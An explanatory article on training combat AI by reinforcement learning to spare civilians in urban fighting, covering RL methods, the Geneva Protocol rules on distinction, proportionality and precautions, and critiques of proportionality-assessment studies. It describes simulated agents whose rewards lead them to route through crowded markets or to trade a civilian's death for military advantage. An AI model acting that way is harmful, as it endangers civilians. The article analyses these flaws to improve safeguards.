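# Training a combat AI in simulation to protect civilians in urban fighting

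## Combat AI, reinforcement learning and the urban setting

Combat AI is software that makes or proposes decisions in fighting, such as which way a vehicle turns, which unit goes to which district, or what an officer might attack next. Reinforcement learning can train such software by trial and error. A program acts, receives a score for the result, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that score well. Defence companies and military researchers already use the method for air combat and wargames. Whether it can also produce a system that reaches its objectives in a city while sparing civilians depends on what the program observes, how its actions are scored, and whether the simulated city includes civilians.

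### Controllers, commanders and advisers

A controller is a combat AI that steers one vehicle. One example is Centaur, an agent from the defence company Helsing, which the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew in a Gripen E fighter in May and June 2025. Breaking Defense reported that Centaur took over the aircraft for some manoeuvres and cued the pilot to fire missiles. On the third flight, it faced a real Gripen D in simulated combat, according to Osborne's *Helsing And Saab-Developed Artificial Intelligence Flies Gripen*. Army Recognition's *Saab tests AI controlled Gripen E fighter jet against human pilot* reports that Helsing had trained Centaur by reinforcement learning in simulators, where it played against itself in thousands of parallel runs.

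A commander AI directs several units but leaves them to handle their own movement. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) built a commander for Atlatl, a deliberately simple wargame from the US Naval Postgraduate School. The learned part picks one of 49 areas on the map, and three units that follow fixed rules go there and fight. Against a rule-based opponent, this hybrid averaged a score of 490, compared with about −1 for fixed rules alone and −603 when reinforcement learning controlled every unit directly. The advantage was uneven, with the hybrid scoring only 13 in one of the five training runs, and it was tested against only one opponent. *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a similar split for aircraft, with a commander that switches each plane between three learned flying styles.

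An AI adviser affects the battlefield only when a person acts on its output. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military, merges intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. Its users identify targets, weigh responses and track outcomes in one interface, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*. It has more than 100,000 users, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Defence officials claim they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours, or roughly one every three minutes (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many staff work in parallel, so this figure doesn't show how long anyone spent on a single target, but an adviser can evidently determine how fast the people who should be checking it work. A newer tool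 is meant to give commanders new target options even faster, judging by the title of Tucker (2026), *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*.

Neither Terrill nor ExecutiveGov describes any part of Maven as trained by reinforcement learning. But an AI commander trained that way becomes an adviser as soon as a human has to approve its orders. Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent*, trained an agent to lead companies in a battalion-level wargame and want it to work with a military operator, who can change its objective in plain language. Centaur also both acted and advised, since it flew the aircraft but only gave the pilot a cue on weapons.

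### Perception and decision

Any combat AI has to turn sensor data into a description of the scene, then choose an action based on it. Engineers usually train the perception part on thousands of images that people have labelled ("truck", "person"), adjusting a neural network until its output matches the labels. The decision part, called the policy, is a learned rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. Engineers rarely have correct answers to train the policy on, because nobody can say for every moment of a battle which move was correct. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a score for the outcome.

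The encoder, which compresses images, and the policy are not always separate. Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) draws them as separate boxes, but it also describes a well-known program that learned to play Atari games directly from the screen.

Wargame research mostly leaves out perception. *Localized Observation Abstraction Using Piecewise Linear Spatial Decay for Reinforcement Learning* (Black and Darken, 2024) lists the inputs to an Atlatl agent as 18 map layers, which cover the position, type and health of the units, the terrain, the side that last held each city, and a few items about the state of play. None of the layers represents civilians, so an inhabited block and an empty one produce the same numbers, and the policy cannot treat them differently. A civilian layer is easy to add to a simulator, but in the field a perception system would have to fill it in,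 and the policy would act on that system's mistakes. If the system labels a man with a ladder as a man with a launcher, a policy that never fires on anyone labeled a civilian does not protect him.

### One simulated mission, step by step

Suppose a simulated vehicle has to reach a crossroads that its side wants to hold. The shorter route takes three moves and runs through a market street, while a ring road takes five.

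The *agent* is the program that drives the vehicle. At the start it receives an *observation* consisting of its own position, the known enemy units and the type of each neighbouring block. Its policy assigns probabilities to the available *actions*, say 50% for the market street and 50% for the ring road, and the agent draws one. The simulator computes the result and returns a new observation and a *reward*, the number that the agent learns to maximise over time. The reward is 10 on arrival and zero on every other move. The cycle repeats until the vehicle arrives, is lost or runs out of moves, and the whole run is called an *episode*.

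To compare episodes the algorithm adds up the rewards, and it usually gives later ones less weight. This is *discounting*. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total, or return, is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward after the first action, r₁ after the second, and so on. At γ = 0.9 the market street yields 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 and the ring road 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. At γ = 1 both routes are worth 10 and the agent has no reason to hurry. At γ = 0 it cares only about the very next reward and, three moves out, has nothing to steer by.

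The next step is the *policy update*. The market street did better than the ring road, so the algorithm slightly raises the probability of choosing it, perhaps from 50% to 52%, and runs more episodes. Enemy movements and luck vary between episodes, so the agent learns to maximise its average reward. After thousands of episodes it drives through the market almost every time, although nobody instructed it to prefer crowded streets. The reward does not take account of the people in the market, so they do not affect the route.

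### Q-learning and PPO

Tabular Q-learning keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every action. Each entry, Q(s, a), estimates the return from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move the algorithm corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The step size η sets how far the entry moves towards its new value. *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, γ = 0.9 and η = 1. After the first episode only the last square has a value, 1. In the second episode the square before it gets 0.9, and in the third the first square gets 0.81, so values spread back from the goal by one square per episode. To find the goal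 at all, the agent must sometimes ignore the table and act at random, which is called exploration. If it keeps trying every action in every situation, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table provably converges to the right values. But the table becomes too large in Atlatl, where twelve units on a board of a hundred hexagons can stand in more than 10²³ arrangements. Black and Darken therefore replaced it with a neural network that estimates the entries, although the convergence proof does not apply to networks.

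Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, adjusts the policy's probabilities directly. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes how it alternates between running the current policy to gather a batch of experience and using that batch to improve the policy. For each action in the batch, the algorithm estimates an advantage A, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's average from that situation. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and the rest less likely. A lucky batch could change the policy far too much, so PPO limits the gain from changing an action's probability. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old one, the algorithm maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A), where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds. With ε = 0.2, if an action with a probability of 0.50 turned out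 well, raising its probability above 0.60 brings no further gain. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy 0 and the best result 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. The version without clipping averaged −0.39, pulled down by one task on which training left the robot worse than random. Clipping only limits how fast a policy changes, so the policy can still develop a harmful habit in small steps.

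### Why the trials run in simulation

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need millions of interactions to produce even a usable policy, according to *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025), and *SLAC* (2025) puts the number as high as billions for PPO and similar methods. Black and Darken stopped training their commander at ten million steps, while its score was still rising. Möbius and colleagues used a variant of PPO to run a billion simulated steps in seven days on a single server. At one second per step, the same experience would take about 32 years in real time. Helsing's vice president for AI claims that Centaur gains the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's experience in a few hours, but this is a company figure and depends on what counts as experience.

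Exploration is the more important reason to train in simulation. Black and Darken's commander began by choosing entirely at random, and the random share of its choices fell linearly to 1% by the end of training, so about half of its ten million decisions were random. In a wargame, random decisions lose some points. With live weapons in an inhabited street, they would mean sending units to fight in randomly chosen places millions of times, and the early policy would be lethal to its own side as well as to everyone else.

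Results from robotics suggest that the need for millions of trials may shrink. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, reports one system that learned assembly and cable routing on real hardware in 25 to 50 minutes, and another that went from about 50% success to 100% with a few dozen demonstrations and a human who stepped in during training. *The Open Ant* (2026) notes another advantage of learning on hardware, which is that the policy has no simulator errors to exploit. But a robot that drops a cable can try again, and *Physical AI* still recommends human oversight and physical safeguards for such work. A wrong shot in a street cannot be undone, so the objection to training a combat agent among civilians would stand even if it needed only a hundred trials.

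An agent trained in simulation learns the simulator's world, which differs from the real one (the sim-to-real gap), and learns nothing about whatever the simulator leaves out.

### What makes a city hard

In Atlatl, a city is one or two grey hexagons that are worth points to whoever holds them. A real district is full of people, and fighting there risks civilian harm, meaning death or injury of civilians and damage to civilian objects. Several features of cities make that harm hard to foresee and hard to learn from.

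Because fighters are a small minority among residents, even a perception system with a low error rate can flag more civilians than fighters. A system that finds all five fighters in a district but mistakes 1% of the 1,000 civilians there for fighters would flag fifteen people, ten of them civilians. In open country with five fighters and ten civilians, the same system would mistake a civilian for a fighter about once in ten battles.

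A city is only partly observable because walls hide most of what matters. The same view, such as a closed door, can occur in many different states of the world, and each may call for a different action. A policy that remembers earlier observations copes better. But *Reinforcement Learning* notes that such policies typically do not plan to gather information, because they contain no explicit measure of their own uncertainty, although some training methods can lead them to do so. For example, an agent might remember that a family went into a house but never check whether they have left.

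Civilians also move, partly because of the fighting, so an estimate of expected harm (the average harm foreseen before an action) can go out of date between the observation and the act. A courtyard that was empty a few minutes earlier can fill when explosions two streets away send residents to its cellar. The agent's own actions cause some of this movement, so an agent trained in a simulator where civilians stand still or wander at random would learn to predict their locations incorrectly.

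A building can have several uses at once, such as a firing position on the roof, flats below it and a clinic on the ground floor. Only the roof has military value in this case, but an attack on it can damage the whole building. A map that gives each cell one terrain type, as Atlatl's does, cannot represent this.

Some of the harm reaches people who are nowhere near the fighting. Water pumps, hospital equipment and refrigerators for medicine run on electricity, so the loss of one substation can leave a whole district without clean water for days. Standard reinforcement learning is poorly suited to such delayed effects because discounting reduces their weight. At the factor of 0.93 that Black and Darken used, harm that arrives fifty decisions later counts for less than 3% of the same harm now. Harm that arrives after the episode ends isn't counted at all. If the mission ends at noon and the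 hospital's generator fails the next morning, the failure doesn't affect the return unless the designers keep simulating the city after the fighting ends or penalize the agent for the foreseeable harm when it acts.

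## What the law asks, and three goals a trainer could set

A designer who penalises an agent for foreseeable harm has to decide which harm counts and how much is too much. The law of war already binds armed forces on both points, though it sets no numerical limit. The main treaty rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977). According to the ICRC's casebook, customary law contains parallel rules for wars between states and for civil wars. Customary law comes from what states do and accept as binding, so it also covers countries that never joined the treaty, such as the United States.

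The casebook sets out the tests in order. First, the target must be lawful (distinction). If it is, the incidental harm to civilians must not be excessive (proportionality), and the attacker must still take every feasible step to reduce that harm (precautions). According to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, using AI to select targets does not change these requirements.

### Distinction

Under Article 48, the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 protects civilians from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers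 a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

Under both articles, the legal status of a person or building depends on the circumstances at the time. A school used as a firing position yesterday may be an ordinary school again today. If a simulator gave each person and building one label for the whole episode, the agent would learn a simpler rule than the real one.

When in doubt, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian (Article 50) and presume that a house, school or place of worship has no military use (Article 52). The Protocol sets no percentage for doubt. But in the earlier example of a district with five fighters, ten of the fifteen people whom the perception system flags are civilians. A flagged person therefore has a two-in-three chance of being a civilian, which is clearly enough doubt for Article 50 to apply.

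Some provisions matter especially in cities. A few fighters in a crowd do not turn the crowd into a military target. An attacker may not bombard several clearly separate military objectives in a town as if they were one. If the enemy unlawfully uses civilians as shields, the attacker still has its duties towards them.

How a force distinguishes civilians from combatants also affects how much civilian harm it reports. *The Emergence of Armed Drones and Today's Collateral Damage Problem*, by US Army captain Henry, cites two estimates of the civilian share of drone strike victims in 2011. Columbia Law School put it at 35% and US counterterrorism officials at 2.5%. Henry attributes the gap mainly to different definitions of a combatant. A simulator's count of civilian harm also depends on that definition, so two teams that define combatants differently could train on identical battles and record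 very different amounts of civilian harm.

### Proportionality

Even when the target is lawful, Article 51 prohibits an attack if the civilian harm that "may be expected" would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". "Excessive" is a comparison, so a small amount of harm can be unlawful if the gain is trivial, and a larger amount can be lawful if the gain is great. The Practical Guide notes that there is no pre-defined table a commander could use to make this comparison. Two competent officers can judge the same facts differently, and a trainer who needs a number has to choose one, because the treaty does not provide it.

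The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that both sides of the comparison depend on what the attacker could foresee before the attack. An unforeseeable disaster therefore does not make the decision unlawful, while a reckless attack is still unlawful even if no civilians were there.

*Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017), an article on explosive weapons in populated areas, finds a growing consensus that attackers must count reasonably foreseeable knock-on effects, although the exact scope of this duty is unsettled. A plausible example is a district losing its water when a substation fails. If a trainer leaves such effects out of the harm count, the agent learns to minimise harm under a narrower definition than many lawyers now accept.

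A trainer also has to decide whom to include in the count of incidental harm. Adams (2017) argues that wounded combatants remain combatants, so harm to them does not count as incidental. Article 41 nevertheless forbids targeting them once their wounds have left them unable to defend themselves, provided that they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. On Adams's reading, an agent could leave such a soldier out of its estimate of incidental harm but could not target him.

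### Precautions

Article 57 sets a general duty to take constant care to spare civilians, then lists specific steps. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise incidental harm, and refrain from disproportionate attacks. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. They must give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it. Where several military objectives offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

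These duties are separate from proportionality. In a report on an expert meeting, the ICRC explains that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm. So an attack can pass the proportionality test and still be unlawful because a less harmful way of achieving the same result was available. Queguiner regards the duties as clear standards of conduct despite their flexible wording, which allows for mistakes people make in war. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions* gives the general rule that a higher risk to civilians calls for more care. Diakonia adds that the central duties are also part of customary law.

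The hardest part for a designer may be that the duty to take precautions continues after the decision to attack. According to a paper from a Sanremo roundtable (IIHL, 2021), the duty usually lasts until the attack takes place and sometimes into it, and it falls on anyone with the authority and practical ability to take precautions. An agent that stops looking once it commits to an attack cannot meet this duty. Soldiers have had the same difficulty. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes air strikes in Afghanistan that began when troops under fire called for help and sometimes continued after the danger had passed, without the closer look at civilian risk that an ordinary strike required.

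### How armed forces estimate harm beforehand

To judge in advance whether an attack would be proportionate, a commander needs a forecast of its effects. Many armed forces produce one through collateral damage estimation, in which trained analysts use maps, imagery and population data to estimate the harm to people and buildings near the target. In the United States and France, the estimate informs the commander's judgment but does not replace it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) requires US commanders to use such a method when they evaluate proportionality. France has its own method, which its joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents as a tool to support decisions rather than a restrictive framework.

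The US method leaves out civilians whose presence nobody can predict with reasonable certainty, such as people walking down the street or passing in cars. This gap matters a great deal in a city. The method also assumes that weapons work as designed and excludes secondary explosions, for example from ammunition stored in a building. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state these limits and recommend watching an area over time to learn when civilians gather there. A later edition is classified, so outsiders cannot check whether it closes the gap. Henry adds that the method was designed for fixed targets and works poorly for moving or urgent ones.

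An estimate can also go out of date. Lewis and Ilachinski, drawing on several thousand real incidents of civilian harm, found that forces may fixate on the target and miss people who come into view. They also describe second strikes on the same place that harmed first responders, because the first strike had changed who was there and the estimate for the second was inadequate. They suggest AI that compares the images behind an estimate with newer ones and alerts the crew to changes, such as extra vehicles beside a building.

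The quality of the forecasts is in dispute. Marc Garlasco, a former US targeting official who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily in 2021 that the US military never checked anticipated deaths against actual ones, because it had stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. He recalled using old census figures for Iraq in 2003, which biased the models. A Pentagon spokesman replied that statistics on a single estimation tool are generally impractical because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Lewis disagreed, pointing to observed differences between predicted and actual harm.

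For training, Lewis has the stronger argument. The only way to tell whether a forecast of 1 means one casualty on average is to compare many such forecasts with what followed. A trainer who takes expected harm from an unchecked military model passes its errors on to the agent. Institutional support for this kind of checking has been uncertain. Finkelstein (2025), in *The Pentagon is About to Make a Big Mistake on Civilian Harm*, reported that officials had marked the Pentagon's civilian harm mitigation plan and its centre of excellence for elimination.

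### Casualty cut-off values

For some years, US forces set a numerical threshold for the estimate, called the noncombatant casualty cut-off value. Adams defines it as the maximum number of possible civilian and noncombatant casualties per strike that a given decision maker could approve. A strike expected to exceed that number could still go ahead, but a higher authority had to approve it, in some cases the defense secretary or the president.

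Defense Daily traces the idea to 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, when a military lawyer stopped a strike on the Taliban leader Mullah Omar because nobody could prove who the four people around him were. US Central Command later wanted a figure agreed in advance so that such disputes would not delay strikes. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, although Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel who helped run the campaign against Islamic State, said that it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. When Gersten asked Central Command for a higher value, such as 15, it always told him to do as he saw best, so for him, at least, the limit only meant that he had to call first.

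The Pentagon dropped the values from its doctrine in 2018 because it found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods of the monitoring group Airwars saw strong evidence that lower values led to less civilian harm, since they made commanders think about people they could not see from the air. The retired general David Deptula objected that a value of zero "far exceeds the standards of international law" and prolongs a campaign, which gives an enemy such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Defense Daily gives no figures for either claim. Both could be right, because Woods is talking about harm from strikes and Deptula about harm over the whole war.

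### Three training goals

A trainer could turn this legal and military practice into at least three goals for the agent: avoid all civilian harm, keep the expected harm of each attack under a fixed cap, or weigh expected harm against military advantage. Three invented attacks show how the goals differ. Each has a lawful target, and expected harm is the expected number of civilian casualties.

The cap on expected harm is 5. Attack A offers a minor advantage with an expected harm of 1. Attack B offers a major advantage, also with an expected harm of 1, but an alternative that gives the same advantage would cause only 0.1. Attack C offers a major advantage with an expected harm of 6, and no less harmful alternative exists.

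| | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | minor | major | major |
| Expected harm | 1 | 1 (alternative: 0.1) | 6 |
| No civilian harm | forbids | forbids | forbids |
| Cap of 5 | allows | allows | forbids |
| Harm weighed against advantage | probably forbids | allows, but prefers the alternative | depends on the exchange rate |
| The law | probably forbids as excessive | probably forbids for want of precautions | arguable |

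*No civilian harm* is stricter than the law on incidental harm, which can permit such harm if the attacker meets both of the ICRC's conditions. The goal rules out even the gentler alternative to Attack B. Taken literally, it would stop almost every operation in an inhabited city, since military operations always carry some risk to civilians, as Lewis and Ilachinski note. The agent's safest policy would be to stay where it is. A trainer would have to tolerate some tiny risk, which would turn the goal into a very low cap. The goal also doesn't cover everything that the law protects, because an agent that never harms a civilian could still fire on soldiers who are surrendering.

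*A fixed cap* is looser than the law in some cases and stricter in others. It allows Attack A because it ignores the attack's purpose. It allows Attack B because 1 and 0.1 are both below 5, so the agent has no reason to look for the less harmful option. But it blocks Attack C, which a lawyer might defend if the advantage is great enough. A cap on each attack also does not limit total harm. A hundred attacks with an expected harm of 4 each would all pass, with an expected total of 400 casualties.

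The cap does have the practical advantage that an outsider can read it, test it and notice when someone raises it. A less strict version, modelled on the American cut-off values, would have the agent refer an attack above the cap to a human instead of ruling it out. Attack C would then go to someone who can argue about it. But referrals would not protect civilians if the human approved every attack, and Gersten's experience is a warning that this could happen.

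*Weighing harm against advantage* comes closest to proportionality, but it requires an exchange rate between the two, which the law does not provide. Suppose a minor advantage is worth 2 points, a major one is worth 20, and each expected casualty subtracts 3. Attack A scores −1, so the agent rejects it. Attack C scores 2, so the agent carries it out. If each casualty subtracts 4 instead, Attack C scores −4 and the agent rejects it. Attack C is open to argument under the law, but the trainer settles it by choosing 3 or 4, probably months before anyone knows of the target.

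Weighing handles Attack B better than the cap does. The attack scores 17 and the gentler alternative 19.7, so an agent that compares the two picks the alternative. But the alternative must be among the agent's available actions, and discounting can reverse the choice. If the alternative takes two moves longer, a discount factor of 0.9 reduces its score to about 16, and the agent launches Attack B. Where the delay has no military importance, Article 57 would still require the alternative.

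The verdicts in the last row of the table are judgments. A lawyer could defend Attack A by showing that its advantage is greater than it seems, or Attack B by showing that the alternative was not feasible in the time available. For Attack C, the argument would depend on how concrete the major advantage is and how reliable the figure of 6 is, since the estimate may leave out passers-by.

### Why distinction cannot be a weight in a sum

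A single score that awards points for advantage and subtracts a penalty for every civilian casualty does not enforce distinction. For example, a baker might supply bread to enemy fighters but take no part in the fighting. His death would force them to withdraw, which is a major advantage. With the numbers above, an attack on him scores 20 − 3 = 17, the same as Attack B, so the agent carries it out. The law forbids this attack whatever the advantage, and Article 57 states that none of its provisions may be construed as authorising attacks on civilians.

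A larger penalty does not solve the problem. At 25 points per casualty, the attack on the baker scores −5, but an advantage worth 30 would make the score positive again. A large enough advantage can outweigh any finite penalty. An infinite penalty would always protect the baker, but it would also forbid all incidental harm, as the zero-harm goal does. The score penalizes a civilian's death equally whether or not the attacker aimed at him, but the law treats the two cases differently.

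Distinction therefore has to be applied before the sum, to decide which attacks the agent may consider. One way to do this is to remove attacks on unlawful targets from the agent's available actions, so that it cannot choose them however large the advantage.

The agent never knows for certain who is a fighter, so its designer has to set how sure it must be before it treats a person as a possible target. The Protocol doesn't supply that threshold, and the agent should not be able to lower it in exchange for points. Suppose the designer instead counted the doubt as expected harm, so that an attack on someone the agent is 95% sure is a fighter added 0.05 civilian deaths to the sum. The agent could then attack even a probable civilian whenever the advantage was large enough, although the rule on doubt requires the attacker to treat that person as a civilian.

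Misidentification is also the error that harm estimates are least able to reveal. Lewis and Ilachinski observe that a precision weapon does not protect civilians whom an attacker has mistaken for a military target. The agent counts such a person as a fighter, so he adds nothing to expected civilian harm. If he were alone in an empty field, the agent would forecast zero harm, and attacking him would satisfy all three training goals.

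### Expected harm and actual harm

On 17 March 2017, a US air strike in West Mosul targeted two snipers on the second floor of a building. According to Defense Daily's account of the Pentagon's later report, the strike also set off explosives that Islamic State had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. The general who approved the strike did not know civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known.

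Defense Daily argues that the Protocol would not have made the strike illegal. That holds for proportionality if nobody could reasonably have expected those deaths. It is less clear whether the strike met the rule on precautions, because bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days and Central Command had received conflicting information about whether the risk to civilians was high. An attacker can't rely on not knowing something that a feasible check would have revealed.

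Reinforcement learning normally scores an agent on the outcomes of its actions. If a simulator penalized the agent for actual casualties, it would receive a penalty of more than 100 for the Mosul decision in that episode, and no penalty for a reckless shot into a busy street that happened to hit nobody. In a single episode, such a reward can punish a defensible decision and leave an indefensible one unpunished.

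Averaging over many runs brings the recorded harm closer to the expected harm. Suppose that Attack B has a 10% chance of hitting a group of ten people and otherwise harms nobody. Its expected harm is 0.1 × 10 = 1, but a single run produces either 0 or 10. If the simulator runs the attack ten times, there is about a 35% chance that it records no harm at all. After 100 runs the average is typically within about 0.3 of the true value, and after 10,000 runs within about 0.03. Because the agent learns to maximise its average reward over many episodes, it gradually responds to expected harm even though each individual score reflects luck. A designer can also build expected harm into the score directly, by rerunning the same decision many times and penalising the agent by the average harm when it acts. This takes a lot of computation. A hundred reruns for each of the ten million decisions in Black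 and Darken's training would come to a billion, so a designer would probably reserve them for decisions to attack.

The accuracy of the average depends on how realistic the simulated city is. If none of its buildings ever contains a hundred hidden people or a hidden store of explosives, the expected harm of a strike like the one in Mosul will be near zero however many times the simulator repeats it. A simulator based on the American estimation method would have this fault because the method omits both unpredictable passers-by and secondary explosions.

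The average also depends on what the agent knew when it acted. A policy that never checks a building learns the average harm over all buildings that look the same from outside. That average may be an accurate forecast given what the policy knows, but Article 57 would have required it to look more closely if it could.

A designer should also score military advantage by its expected value. The law compares expected harm with the advantage the attacker anticipated, but a typical reward counts the advantage only once the crossroads has fallen. An attack with a one-in-a-hundred chance of a major gain should not receive the full value of that gain in the run where it succeeds. If a designer averages the harm but scores lucky victories at full value, the comparison is biased towards attacking.

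## Training a model to judge proportionality

A trainer can ask experts to judge many attacks and reward an agent for reaching the same verdicts, instead of deciding how much harm a given advantage justifies. The agent then needs no definition of "excessive", because it learns from the attacks the experts call excessive.

*Q-Learning Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations* (Clara Maathuis, 2026) uses tabular Q-learning to train an agent to judge whether an attack is proportional. Maathuis's companion study, *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models*, does the same with PPO and an older algorithm, SARSA. Maathuis, of the Open University of the Netherlands, presents both as decision support for people who select targets. The agent receives a short description of a proposed attack and labels it "proportional" or "disproportional", but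 doesn't move or shoot.

### Fifty-four attacks and an expert rule

The description has four features. Civilian injury, civilian deaths and military advantage can each be low, medium or high, and damage to civilian objects is yes or no. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 54 possible descriptions, or states.

An expert rule gives each state one correct answer. Neither study prints the whole rule, but a third paper from 2026, Maathuis's *System Dynamics Model for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, uses a table of the same 54 combinations and gives one entry as an example. In that entry, an attack is disproportional if injuries are low, deaths are medium, civilian objects are damaged and the advantage is low. Maathuis based the data on an earlier ontology (a formal map of concepts and how they relate) of cyber operations, so the rule did not originate in urban fighting.

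In training, the program draws one of the 54 states uniformly at random. The agent receives +10 if its answer matches the expert rule and −10 if it does not, and the program then draws the next state. Maathuis ran each algorithm on two versions of the task, one where the injury feature covers only physical injury and another where it also covers psychological harm. Both versions have 54 states.

| Share of the 54 states answered correctly | Physical harm only | With psychological harm |
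|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 100% | 100% |
| PPO | 100% | 100% |
| SARSA | about 44% | about 41% |

SARSA stands for state, action, reward, state, action, the five items that go into each correction. It corrects a table of values as Q-learning does, with one change to the formula:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

SARSA uses the value of a′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is random, while Q-learning uses the value of the best next action. A vehicle that sometimes steers at random while learning to drive beside a canal will learn under SARSA to keep away from the edge, because a random move could put it in the water. Q-learning assumes perfect steering from the next move on, so the vehicle may settle on the edge as the shortest route.

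### A perfect score on a memorised table

Maathuis tested each agent on the same 54 states it had trained on, so a perfect score means the agent had memorised the rule table. The table is easy to memorise because each state has only two possible answers, and one reward shows which is correct. A reward of +10 confirms the agent's answer, and −10 means the other answer is right. A program that recorded these results would have the whole table once it had seen every state, which takes about 250 random draws on average.

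A table of values also can't generalise from one state to another. It has separate entries for each state, so learning that an attack with medium deaths is disproportional does not affect the entries for the same attack with high deaths. If Maathuis had left ten states out of training, their entries would have stayed at the starting value of zero and the agent's answers for them would have been arbitrary. The PPO agent has the same limitation because it also stores separate values for each state instead of using a neural network. Maathuis acknowledges possible overfitting, where an agent fits its training data too closely to handle other cases, and suggests adding variables and data. A better test would use an agent that can generalise, train it on only some of the states, and check its answers on the rest.

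The task also lacks the usual reason for using reinforcement learning, which is that an agent's actions affect what happens next. Here the program draws the next state at random, regardless of the agent's answer. No attack follows a verdict of "proportional", and no civilians flee. The discount factor of 0.9 adds an estimate of future reward to the value of each answer, but on average it adds the same amount to both, so it cannot help the agent choose. The expert rule also gives the correct answer for every state, so a programmer could have copied it into the software instead of training an agent.

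In *Genetic Algorithms for Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations*, Maathuis used a method that directly rewards copying an expert rule. Each candidate policy is a row of 54 answers, scored by how many match the rule. The program starts with 50 to 100 random rows, combines the better ones and occasionally changes an answer. With physical harm only, the best row matched all 54 answers by generation 120. With psychological harm, it matched 52 by generation 250. Maathuis attributes the shortfall to a more complex rule, but that is doubtful because each answer is scored independently, so changing which answers are correct doesn't affect how hard the search is. Luck in a single run could account for the two missing answers.

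The same doubt applies to the Q-learning agent, which took about 200 episodes to level off when the rule included psychological harm and about 100 when it didn't. For the version with psychological harm, Maathuis had also doubled the share of random answers to 20% and cut the step size from 0.1 to 0.01, which slows learning whatever the rule.

Much of the legal judgment happens before the agent receives its four features, because someone has to decide how many deaths count as "medium" and what makes an advantage "high". Attack C from the previous section has a major advantage and an expected harm of 6. A rule table might approve it if 6 counts as medium and reject it if 6 counts as high, and in that case whoever sets the boundary decides the outcome. The features also leave out whether the target is lawful and whether a less harmful alternative exists. Killing the baker to make enemy fighters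 withdraw would appear as an attack with few deaths and a high advantage. Someone else would have to apply distinction before the agent was used, and the agent would not check for precautions.

### SARSA's unexplained reward

Maathuis gives two reasons for SARSA's low accuracy: bootstrapping bias, which can arise when an algorithm corrects one estimate with another, and too little exploration of a larger set of states. Neither fits the set-up well. Q-learning also corrects estimates with estimates, and it got every state right with the same step sizes, exploration rates and number of states. Since the next state does not depend on the answer, the correct answer in each state should end up about 20 points ahead of the wrong one under SARSA as well.

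The rewards make the result harder to understand. With physical harm only, SARSA's reward levelled off at about +48 an episode. But if an agent gains 10 points for a right answer and loses 10 for a wrong one, being right 44% of the time gives it an average of 0.44 × 10 − 0.56 × 10 = −1.2 points per answer, so its average total would be negative at any episode length.

Neither study gives the number of answers per episode, but the Q-learning results allow an estimate. An agent that has learned the whole table and answers at random one time in ten will be right 95% of the time and earn 9 points per answer. Maathuis reports 45 to 55 points per episode for that agent, which implies five or six answers. The version with psychological harm gives the same estimate, with 8 points per answer and 40 to 50 per episode. If SARSA's episodes were as long, +48 would mean the agent was right at least 90%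 of the time.

So the reward and the accuracy cannot both describe the same agent on the same rule. An error in scoring the finished table would explain the mismatch, and so would a reward curve from a different run. Maathuis does not address the mismatch, yet concludes that PPO is the better choice where an operation demands uncompromising legal compliance. The comparison can't support that conclusion until someone explains the SARSA figures.

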